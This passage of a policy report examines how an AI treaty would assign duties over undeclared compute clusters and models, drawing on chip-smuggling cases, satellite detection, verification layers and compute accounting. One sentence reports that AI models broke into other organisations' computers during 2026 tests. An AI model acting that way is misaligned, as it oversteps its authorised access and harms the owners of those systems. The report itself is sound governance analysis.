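According to a legal guide on Mondaq, foreign data centre operators can be liable for restricted chips in their buildings, even if a tenant or the tenant's customer brought them in. The authorities don't usually have to prove intent. The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a single unlicensed export sale of the 2,000 H100s in the earlier example, priced at $60 million, the maximum would be about $120 million.

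This gives the United States some control over clusters it could never inspect by force, but only over their hardware. An owner with a valid licence can obey US export law and still omit the cluster from a declaration to someone else. The export rule of November 2026 partly closes this gap by requiring monthly reports from some recipients. The controls also depend on knowing where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in 2026, would require location tracking for advanced chips sold abroad.

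### One cluster in four states

Suppose officials in state A find an undeclared cluster of 2,000 H100s owned by a company from state B. A developer in state C rents the cluster and has used it to train the model from the earlier example, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A copy of the weights is on a server in state D. All four states belong to a treaty that covers both clusters and models. The table shows which party would bear each duty if the treaty relied on a single ground.

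| Ground | Report | Secure | Examine | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | A, which may not know what they trained | A, for the chips only | A, without the developer's logs | A, which could charge the owner |
| Who owns the chips | B, from its company's records | B, by ordering its company to shut them down | B, from customer and usage records | B's company |
| Who controls the work | C, for the run and the model | C, by ordering the developer to stop and lock the weights | C, from training logs and staff | C's developer |
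| Where a copy of the weights is | D, if it knows about the copy | D, for that copy only | D, by testing the file | Whoever holds the copy |
| Where the developer offers the model | The developer, to each market's regulator | The regulator, by restricting sales | The regulator, through the developer | The developer |
| Whose export law covers the chips | The exporter or operator, if its licence requires reports | The exporting state, by forbidding use or transfer | The exporting state, from licence records | Any company that broke the export rules |

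No single ground is enough. State A can stop the chips within hours but can't reach the weights in States C and D. State C can question the developer's staff but depends on State A to keep the machines unaltered. A treaty would have to combine the grounds, so the states' duties would overlap.

Of the states' overlapping duties, reporting is the easiest to manage. If A, B and C all had to report the cluster, the treaty body might count it three times, or each state might wait for the others to report. Listing the chips' serial numbers would prevent the repeat counting. To prevent waiting, the treaty could require each state to report as soon as it learns of the cluster, whether or not the others have.

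Orders to secure the cluster could conflict. State A might tell everyone to preserve the evidence while C, where the model is illegal, tells the developer to delete it at once. Under US export law, someone who knows that chips were exported illegally may not use, store, sell or dispose of them without permission from the Commerce Department. If the 2,000 H100s were smuggled, B's company could break US law by dismantling them as A had ordered. A treaty could avoid these conflicts by giving preservation orders priority for a fixed period and by having exporting states agree in advance to authorise whatever the treaty requires.

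Secrecy laws could obstruct the examination, because the developer's logs are in C, which may forbid companies to send such records abroad. Under rules from 2021, China's commerce ministry can also order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. Inspectors could examine the logs inside C instead, but they would need C to let them in.

The developer should pay most of the cost, because it chose the run and kept the result. The owner should share the cost if it ignored signs of what its customer was doing. State A could hold the chips until someone paid, which matters if the developer is a shell company with no money. This is fairer than making State A pay for everything as the host, because a small country with cheap electricity may host many clusters whose work it cannot check.

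In some versions of the example, nobody has a duty to act. If the treaty covers only clusters, D does not have to act on the copy. If the rental ended last year and the treaty binds only the state whose developer controls the chips now, C has no duty either. A rule like the chemical weapons treaty's rule on former weapons factories would keep C responsible. Without a treaty, the gap is wider because current AI laws may cover neither the cluster nor an unreleased model.

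### When a buyer finds the cluster

A company that discovers undeclared chips or models in a business it has just bought may be held responsible for the earlier breach. In 2002 the American chemical company Sigma-Aldrich paid $1.76 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports of toxins, including some exports made by a business before Sigma-Aldrich acquired it. A buyer that expects to be blamed has a reason not to look closely, or to keep quiet about what it finds.

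The US Justice Department announced a safe harbour in October 2023 to change that incentive. A buyer that reports a crime at the acquired company within six months of completing the purchase, cooperates and fixes the problem within a year can expect the department not to prosecute it. This applies whether the buyer found the crime before or after the purchase. Prosecutors can extend both deadlines, but a buyer that finds a threat to national security or continuing harm must not wait for them. The purchase must also be genuine, so an owner can't clear its record by selling the business to itself.

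In June 2025 the department applied this approach to White Deer, a private equity firm that had bought the catalyst maker Unicat in 2020. White Deer found that Unicat had been selling to Iran and other countries under sanctions, and reported it about a month later. The report came about ten months after the purchase, but the department declined to prosecute White Deer. Unicat had to give up about $3.3 million.

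An AI authority could copy the leniency but would have to change two terms. Six months, like the chemical treaty's 180 days for old weapons, is too long for a cluster that is still running. The buyer should have to stop and report the work within days of discovering it, but could have longer to reconstruct what happened earlier. The safe harbour announced in 2023 excluded misconduct that the company already had a legal duty to disclose. Leaving an item out of a declaration falls under that exclusion, so an AI rule that kept it would protect almost nobody.

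The buyer can report what others hid, like the governments that replaced Gaddafi and Assad. But protection for the buyer shouldn't extend to the seller or former staff, who may have kept copies of the weights.

### States outside the agreement

A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't joined it, so member states have to use their own ties to the cluster. If state A doesn't join, nobody can send inspectors into the building without its consent. State B can still order its company to stop renting out the chips and hand over its records, and an exporting state can threaten to cut off further supplies.

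A state outside a treaty can also agree to inspections without taking on the treaty's other duties. Richter describes how five European countries that hosted American missiles agreed in December 1987 to let Soviet inspectors in, while the United States kept full responsibility for carrying out the INF Treaty. A host had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight plan, and the inspectors had to reach a site within nine hours of naming it. A country that wanted to host foreign data centres without joining an AI treaty could sign a similar agreement, and treaty members could require this before letting their companies build there.

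The hardest case is a developer in a state that does not join. If C refuses to join, A and B can seal the cluster and keep the chips, but the developer still has the weights. It can run the model on a few machines in C, and members can do little beyond keeping the model out of their markets and refusing to sell the developer more chips. If only D does not join, C can make the developer delete its own copies and ask for the return of the copy in D, but the holder can refuse or secretly keep a duplicate.

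## Whether hidden AI compute and models are found: recorded cases and estimates

No AI treaty is in force, so nobody has found a cluster that a state left out of a treaty declaration. The closest evidence comes from chip smuggling. Since October 2022, US law has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and journalists, prosecutors and researchers have been tracing chips that arrive without one.

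### The servers in Shanghai

In November 2026 reporters identified a rack of restricted chips from loan paperwork. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank and pledged the rack as security. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026), the documents that reached Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number.

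The reporters typed that number into a public warranty database. The entry listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers, and the model name matched the GB300 NVL72. This rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said such machines were too big to smuggle. It holds 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has never been legal to ship to China without a US licence.

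According to the filings, the rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre that local media say has room for up to 800,000 servers. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had reported a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. It also listed 32 servers with an older restricted chip, the H200, but gave no serial numbers, which made them harder to trace.

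Trade records also show that in May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis", under the customs code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is far too much for a storage chassis but plausible for a server with H100-generation chips.

The rack hasn't been traced past the factory because Gigabyte wouldn't tell Bloomberg who first bought it or when, and how it reached China is still unclear. The site has links to Alice Huang, the founder of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US officials are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling and put it on a trade blacklist in November. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware to the site, and the company denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang is due to testify to a Senate committee about export controls on 3 December, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered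 Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* (2026).

The filings also cover only equipment that companies pledged for loans, so they can't show how many more restricted chips the site holds. Nor do they show what anyone computed on the chips. All the evidence is on paper, and a borrower could in principle pledge a rack that is somewhere else.

Even one rack would matter under a strict treaty. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, so the rack is equivalent to about 180, which is 11 times what Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If each H100-equivalent ran at half the H100's peak speed, the rack could perform 10^24 FLOP, the level they would ban, in about four months.

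Shanghai Shuoyao had little reason to keep the serial number from its bank. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in its study of the smuggling trade, *Diversion and resale* (2026). An owner who was hiding chips from its own government, or with its government's help, would be much more careful about what it put in a loan document. The find is therefore better evidence about companies that break a foreign country's rules than about states that cheat on a treaty.

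### Other finds in trade and purchase records

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found smaller flows in similar records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. In export records from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and says its figures almost certainly understate the total.

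Comparing the number of chips a company acquired with the number at its sites can reveal far larger quantities that are unaccounted for. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, since some chips could have been in storage or in transit, but investigators could ask the company to explain it. Inspectors could run the same check on any company if chip makers gave them sales records.

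### What satellite images can show

Large data centres are hard to hide from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation maintains a public database of them. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then look for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Building and air-quality permits often also give the owner's name, the planned number of buildings and the size of the generators.

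The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the computing inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat:

Computing power in watts = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = computing power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies almost exactly the same capacity.

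Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and put the site at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the size of the building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch's method, which relies on visible cooling equipment, doesn't work on them.

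These errors are large compared with the clusters a treaty might cover. An H100 with its share of other equipment draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so a site with 100 megawatts for computing could hold about 67,000 of them. A 1.4-fold error in either direction gives a range of 48,000 to 93,000. The 2,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would need only about 3 megawatts, so if it were added to a site that size, nobody could detect it by counting fans.

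By November 2026 the database covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the rest probably isn't secret, because the researchers concentrate on large sites, mainly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. But if the database misses more than half of the world's capacity when companies mostly aren't trying to hide it, a site's absence from the database means very little. Governments should find more, since they have better satellites and can demand sales records.

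The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses two case studies to test what images add to company statements. The first covers a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images show that construction was less advanced than its announcement suggested.

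The second case, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, involved undeclared equipment. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power the site, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The check worked because the turbines stood outdoors, the permits provided a number to compare with the count, and someone had commissioned a flight. The chips are indoors, so the photographs couldn't have shown whether xAI had installed more than it claimed.

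The Federation of American Scientists concludes that images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding an unknown one, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's experience partly supports this. Its researchers located an Amazon site in Mississippi from images, but only after reading which county the company was building in. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a nearby Meta site. In each case they already had a small area to search.

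Infrared images might show whether a building is in use, since running chips give off heat. A commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026 can take such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The images would still not show whether the heat came from a forbidden training run or from computing a weather forecast.

### Models that outsiders learn about

Outsiders have much less to find when a model stays inside a company, and they usually learn about it because the developer chooses to tell them. For example, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public as of July 2026, but the model's existence was publicly known. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the decision to withhold it as voluntary.

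An incident during testing can also expose an unreleased model. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and the European Commission had to ask the companies how many such incidents there had been. A published result could also reveal an unreleased model, if no released model could have produced it.

Under current laws, a developer may have no duty to declare an unreleased model unless it plans to release the model in the EU and the training compute exceeds the EU's threshold. Someone who learns of a model from an incident normally doesn't know its training compute or the developer's plans, so they can't tell whether the developer failed to make a required declaration.

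### How many chips go undetected

Known cases of smuggling add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total: the gap in Megaspeed's chip count, and a US indictment that accuses people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The indictment alleges that most of this equipment went to China, but it gives a specific figure for only about $510 million of servers that did. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations.

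To estimate the total amount of compute smuggled into China, Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling is detected. Nobody has measured this, so it drew on research into tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% are. It used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

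Epoch AI also made an estimate from the buyers' side, multiplying the number of dealers in China by the quantity each one sells. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the smuggling cases. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring, because both rely on some of the same press reports.

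*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, gives a broadly similar range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. This estimate and Epoch AI's aren't independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

These figures count smuggled chips rather than hidden clusters. Many smuggled chips may be running in publicly known data centres, and a hidden cluster could consist entirely of chips that its owner bought lawfully. The scale of the smuggling is still relevant, because hundreds of thousands of advanced chips were probably smuggled in two years, and most of them have never appeared in an indictment or a news report.

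### Hidden sites, hidden work and six layers of checks

A treaty would give inspectors tools that journalists lack. In a framework led by the research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to search for both hidden data centres and hidden work at known ones. The first three layers rely on technology.

In the first layer, security features inside the chips would record traces of what each chip ran. This offers the closest view of the work, but inspectors must trust chips that the other side may have supplied, and owners may have to replace older ones. In the second, devices would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. In the third, sensors would measure quantities such as power use, so that inspectors could test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Engineers could fit versions of these devices and sensors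 to existing clusters, but much of this technology doesn't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to evade it until research advances considerably.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. States could begin using them almost immediately. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

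The human layers matter most for finding hidden sites. An engineer who has worked at both a declared cluster and a hidden site can report the hidden one, which sensors on the declared cluster can't detect. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because the images are less robust than any of them.

Having several layers of detection helps because a cheater must evade all of them. If each layer caught half of violations and worked independently, a violation would escape three layers 12.5% of the time and six layers about 1.6% of the time. The human layers are unlikely to be that independent, because a small, loyal and isolated staff would produce fewer whistleblowers, reveal less in interviews and offer intelligence agencies fewer sources. The technical layers fail for different reasons, so they are worth developing even though they mainly cover known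 sites.

### How size affects detection

Large clusters are easier to find, and finding them is more urgent because they reach a threshold sooner. Scher and colleagues rate each detection method by cluster size and set a deadline for registering clusters of each size after their draft treaty takes effect. The table gives their ratings for foreign inspectors.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Black-market monitoring |
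|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Not rated useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Very useful |

The times assume that chips train with 8-bit numbers, which makes them about twice as fast as in this report's earlier examples. For three of the four sizes, the deadline falls just before a cluster could complete a banned run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete about ten such runs on the first day, so the draft would have inspectors at the largest sites from the start.

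Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections and whistleblowers as very useful at all four sizes. Sales records are especially useful for smaller clusters, which can't be seen from above but whose chips still came from one of a few manufacturers. The search becomes slow for clusters below 100 chips. The draft allows two years to find every cluster above 16 chips, and the rating for inspections drops to "somewhat useful".

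These ratings are the judgement of people who want the treaty to work, and nobody has tested them in a real search. They also depend on whether inspectors are looking for chips or clusters. Because most chips are in a few large facilities, a search could account for the great majority of chips within days and still miss most of the clusters.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed estimate of how much a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to control AI development together and move their chips into data centres that each side can inspect. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much China could hide.

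In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how investigators would find AI chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators can trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters estimate that these methods would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario then assumes the worst case for the other 1.5%, in which China has hidden them all and is using them to train dangerous military AI.

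The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The branch of the scenario in which China cheats uses a smaller figure of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

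The forecasters expect such a project to fall steadily behind. About half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, giving the lawful effort about 200 times the hidden project's computing power. They calculate that the hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. They think inspectors would very probably find a project of that size before then, though they are less sure of this, and they count on better lie detectors and monitoring technology to settle the matter by 2040.

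How much a hidden cluster matters depends heavily on the growth of lawful computing. A cluster of half a million H100s would be huge by today's standards, though somewhat smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Running at half its peak speed, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 11 hours. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the cluster's owner would be a minor competitor. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which caps lawful training at 10^24 FLOP, the same cluster could train the most powerful model in the world. A strict ban therefore needs much better detection than an agreement that lets declared projects advance.

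The forecasters admit substantial uncertainty, and members of the team disagreed about covert projects while they were writing. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers will probably discover a far more efficient way to train AI, which would make modest hardware dangerous and a count of large data centres irrelevant. Another replied that most algorithmic progress itself depends on large amounts of computing power. The scenario also includes efforts to slow research on algorithms. Its authors reason that ideas, unlike chips, leak to covert projects, so it is safer to let the world add chips than to let it improve algorithms quickly.

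A third commenter pointed out that the US and Chinese governments could both build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any private group. If both governments had a very efficient algorithm, either could run it secretly, and counting chips would do little to reassure the other. This is a serious problem for any agreement based on compute. The scenario's defence is to prevent such an algorithm from appearing while the agreement lasts, but detection can't guarantee that.

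### Training spread across many sites

A developer could also divide a run among small clusters in different places. Each would use less power and occupy a more ordinary building, so the methods that work best on large sites would be much less useful. For this reason, Baker and colleagues include large, decentralised collections of chips in their definition of hidden sites.

Decentralised training has been hard to scale up so far because the clusters must keep exchanging data over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. The largest successful run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it still used specialised AI chips. No government could secretly recruit enough ordinary phones and computers to train one frontier model, which would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world by *AI 2040*'s estimate.

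How reassuring this is depends on the threshold. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, then 0.1% of it is 10^24, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Decentralised training may already be able to exceed the limit in the strictest draft, though it is still far too weak to match the leading companies. Sales records would still help inspectors, since spreading chips among 50 buildings doesn't reduce the number someone had to buy.

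### What one find implies

When inspectors find an undeclared cluster, they need to judge whether it is an isolated oversight or part of a deliberate effort to hide computing power. They can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how much one find should change their view.

Suppose the inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that a state is concealing clusters. If it is, they have a 50% chance of finding one in a year of searching. If it isn't, they still have a 5% chance of finding one that somebody forgot to list. After a find, the probability of concealment is:

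(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 53%

Of 1,000 such states, 100 would be concealing clusters, and inspectors would catch 50 of those states. They would also find a forgotten cluster in 45 of the 900 honest states. Finding an undeclared cluster therefore makes concealment slightly more likely than not, which justifies a thorough investigation but is far from proof.

The inputs in this example are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

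| Initial probability of concealment | Find twice as likely under concealment (50% against 25%) | Ten times as likely (50% against 5%) | Fifty times as likely (50% against 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 96% |

Rival governments would start from different rows of the table. A government whose initial suspicion of the state is 1% and one whose initial suspicion is 30% could agree on every fact about the cluster and still end up at 9% and 81%. This may explain some of the political divisions in the weapons cases, though alliances surely explain some too.

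The columns depend on how often honest owners lose track of clusters, which an authority can influence. A country with thousands of data centres and confusing counting rules will have many innocent omissions, so a single find there means little. Clear rules and regular audits would make honest mistakes rarer and each find more informative.

The likelihood that an undeclared cluster was deliberately hidden also depends on who finds it. Suppose a state that is concealing clusters would report one itself only 1% of the time, while an honest state would find and report a forgotten one 5% of the time. A voluntary report then lowers the probability of concealment from 10% to about 2%. A report made the day before an inspection is much weaker evidence of honesty.

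With the original figures, a year without a find reduces the probability of concealment from 10% to about 5.5%. Two finds would raise it from 10% to about 92%, but only if they were independent. If both clusters were missing from the declaration because of the same faulty spreadsheet, the second find would add almost no evidence of concealment.

None of this shows how much remains hidden. If a state has concealed four clusters and inspectors have a 25% chance of finding each, they have a 68% chance of finding at least one, but they will usually miss at least two. They would have to estimate the remainder from evidence at any site they find, such as purchase records, staff and network connections.

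### Does tracking chips mean mass surveillance?

Several readers of *AI 2040* objected that a system able to find nearly every AI chip would amount to a global surveillance state. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten by comparing the proposed rules with American controls on addictive medicines. Under those controls, factories and buyers have to register, accept inspections and keep their stock secure, and most people never notice. He expects regulation of AI chips to rise from average for an American industry to about the 95th percentile. The rules wouldn't apply to phones and laptops, which don't contain chips comparable to an H100. He adds that the Trump administration introduced several similar requirements in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers, and that few people complained.

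He concedes that the plan has drawbacks. It would end the training of new models whose weights anyone can download, and might eventually require taxes on consumer devices or changes to their design. It would also give the American and Chinese governments the power to halt chips in each other's data centres.

The comparison with medicines is persuasive for large clusters, because a few companies own most of them and already keep the necessary records. It is less persuasive for whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, which are aimed at people. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse improved lie detection. They also acknowledge that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. Their main safeguard is to limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

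Scher and colleagues would search for much smaller clusters, down to 16 chips. To find small clusters, their draft relies on informants, undercover purchases and monitoring of the repair trade. That search would reach university departments and small companies with no connection to frontier AI. The critics' objection is much stronger at that level, and each cluster the authorities were looking for would need two years to complete a banned run.

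## Tests of what a discovered cluster or model was used for

When inspectors find an undeclared cluster, they can work out from the hardware the most it could have computed. They need records to learn what it actually computed, and some of the best records exist only if someone installed equipment before the cluster was found. When inspectors find a model, they must reconstruct how it was made.

### The largest run a cluster could have completed

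The usual way of estimating a training run from its hardware also gives an upper bound:

Largest possible run = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second when it trains with 16-bit numbers. Suppose inspectors find 1,000 of them, 180 days after the owner switched them on, and assume 40% utilisation:

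1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1.56 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

On these figures, the cluster alone couldn't have trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It could have trained one with six times the compute at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The answer changes if the inspectors are wrong about the dates or the utilisation:

| Utilisation | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
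|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

At 40% utilisation, a one-month error in the start date changes the estimate by 10^24 FLOP, enough for an entire banned run. The owner would have needed 65% utilisation to pass the EU's threshold within the 180 days. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves around 50%, but that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. So 40% is a reasonable guess, but not an upper limit. At 90%, the same cluster could have performed 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, and training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double any of these FLOP totals.

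If the most computation a cluster could have done is below a threshold even under generous assumptions, the cluster can't have crossed it alone. A total above the threshold shows only that a violation was possible, since the chips may have run weather forecasts or sat idle. The calculation also covers only one cluster, and a developer could have trained the same model partly elsewhere.

### Electricity records

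Most sites have electricity bills, which the utility issues for its own purposes and the owner can't easily alter. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 1,000 H100s draw 1.5 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, they would use about 1,050 megawatt-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the bills for the whole period total only 500 megawatt-hours, the cluster is unlikely to have completed a banned run.

Hourly electricity readings, where the utility kept them, also give some idea of the kind of work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centres' strain on power systems, describes training as a steady load, with thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. The load from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, varies with their requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which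 inference left about 21% of the power capacity to spare and training left about 3%, because in training all the chips peak together. Steady power use is therefore consistent with training, but a long physics simulation could produce it too.

If the readings show the 1,000 chips near full power on 120 of the 180 days and almost idle on the rest, the upper bound falls from 6.2 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

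### Compute accounting

The next step is to subtract the work that the owner can account for. Over 120 days, 1,000 chips provide 2.88 million chip-hours. The owner says that 2 million were used to run a chatbot and the other 880,000 were used for one training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that run would have needed approval but is just below the threshold for the ban.

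Baker and colleagues suggest crediting the owner only with the time that the declared work would have taken if done efficiently:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficient utilisation)

At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the declared run accounts for about 505,000 chip-hours. If the inspectors accept the claim about the chatbot, 375,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is enough for another 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too little for a separate banned run. But if the owner used those chip-hours to continue training the declared model, the model's total would be about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the limit.

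There may be an innocent explanation. If the run really took 880,000 chip-hours, it achieved only 29% utilisation, which is plausible for an inexperienced team. Assuming high efficiency stops a cheater from hiding work behind claims of slow code, but it also casts suspicion on owners whose code was slow. Baker and colleagues propose helping such owners to become more efficient. That would work for a cluster under continuous monitoring, but it can't explain chip-hours already used.

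To account for a cluster's computation, inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the power that the chips drew, although the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling. Or they could check whether the power and data traffic matched the pattern that the declared work should produce. Both methods need more detailed measurements than an electricity bill provides.

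Accounting errors matter more in larger clusters. In a year, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors who leave 10% unexplained can't rule out a banned run. With 100,000 chips, a banned run would be less than 0.1% of the year's compute, far inside any realistic margin of error. Compute accounting therefore suits a high threshold like the EU's much better than a strict ban.

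### Checking the owner's claims

In the example, the amount of unexplained time depends almost entirely on whether the chatbot was real. If the owner made it up, the unexplained time rises to almost 2.4 million chip-hours, enough for about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors can test such claims by repeating part of the claimed work.

To test a training run, an inspector picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). For each pair, the inspector runs the declared code on the declared data, starting from the earlier checkpoint, and checks whether the result approximately matches the later one. If 5% of the intervals between checkpoints in a record are false, checking 60 random intervals gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP with 1,000 intervals, that means repeating 6% of the work, which would take 100 H100s about 13 days at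 half their peak speed.

A match shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result. It doesn't quite show that the owner followed those steps at the time, so Baker and colleagues list further checks. The starting weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random. Each checkpoint should have memorised the data it saw most recently, as models normally do, and its performance should improve at the rate expected from other training runs. Researchers have tested these methods only to a limited extent. The check on data order also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own data as it trains.

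For a chatbot, inspectors would feed a random sample of past prompts to the declared model and compare its answers with the original ones. Even if the owner is honest, the answers can differ because the software picks words at random, handles several users' prompts together, or adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove all of these differences, for example by recording the random choices, repeating whole batches and using integer arithmetic. The test also requires the owner to have kept the prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, but some companies promise customers not to keep their data.

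The inspectors also need somewhere to run these tests without exposing the owner's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a data centre that both sides trust, and calls this "a tall order".

Network records would make it much harder for the owner to invent an account of the computers' use afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published for comment, proposes devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's cables. Inspectors would receive only cryptographic hashes of the traffic, and the owner would keep the data. Months later, the inspectors could pick a random sample of hashes, and the owner would have to produce the matching data inside a sealed evaluation room. A mismatch would mean the owner had altered or lost the data.

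An undeclared cluster will not have these devices fitted. Inspectors would instead have the owner's network logs, which the owner could have edited, and perhaps an internet provider's traffic totals.

| Evidence | Can inspectors obtain it after the find? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
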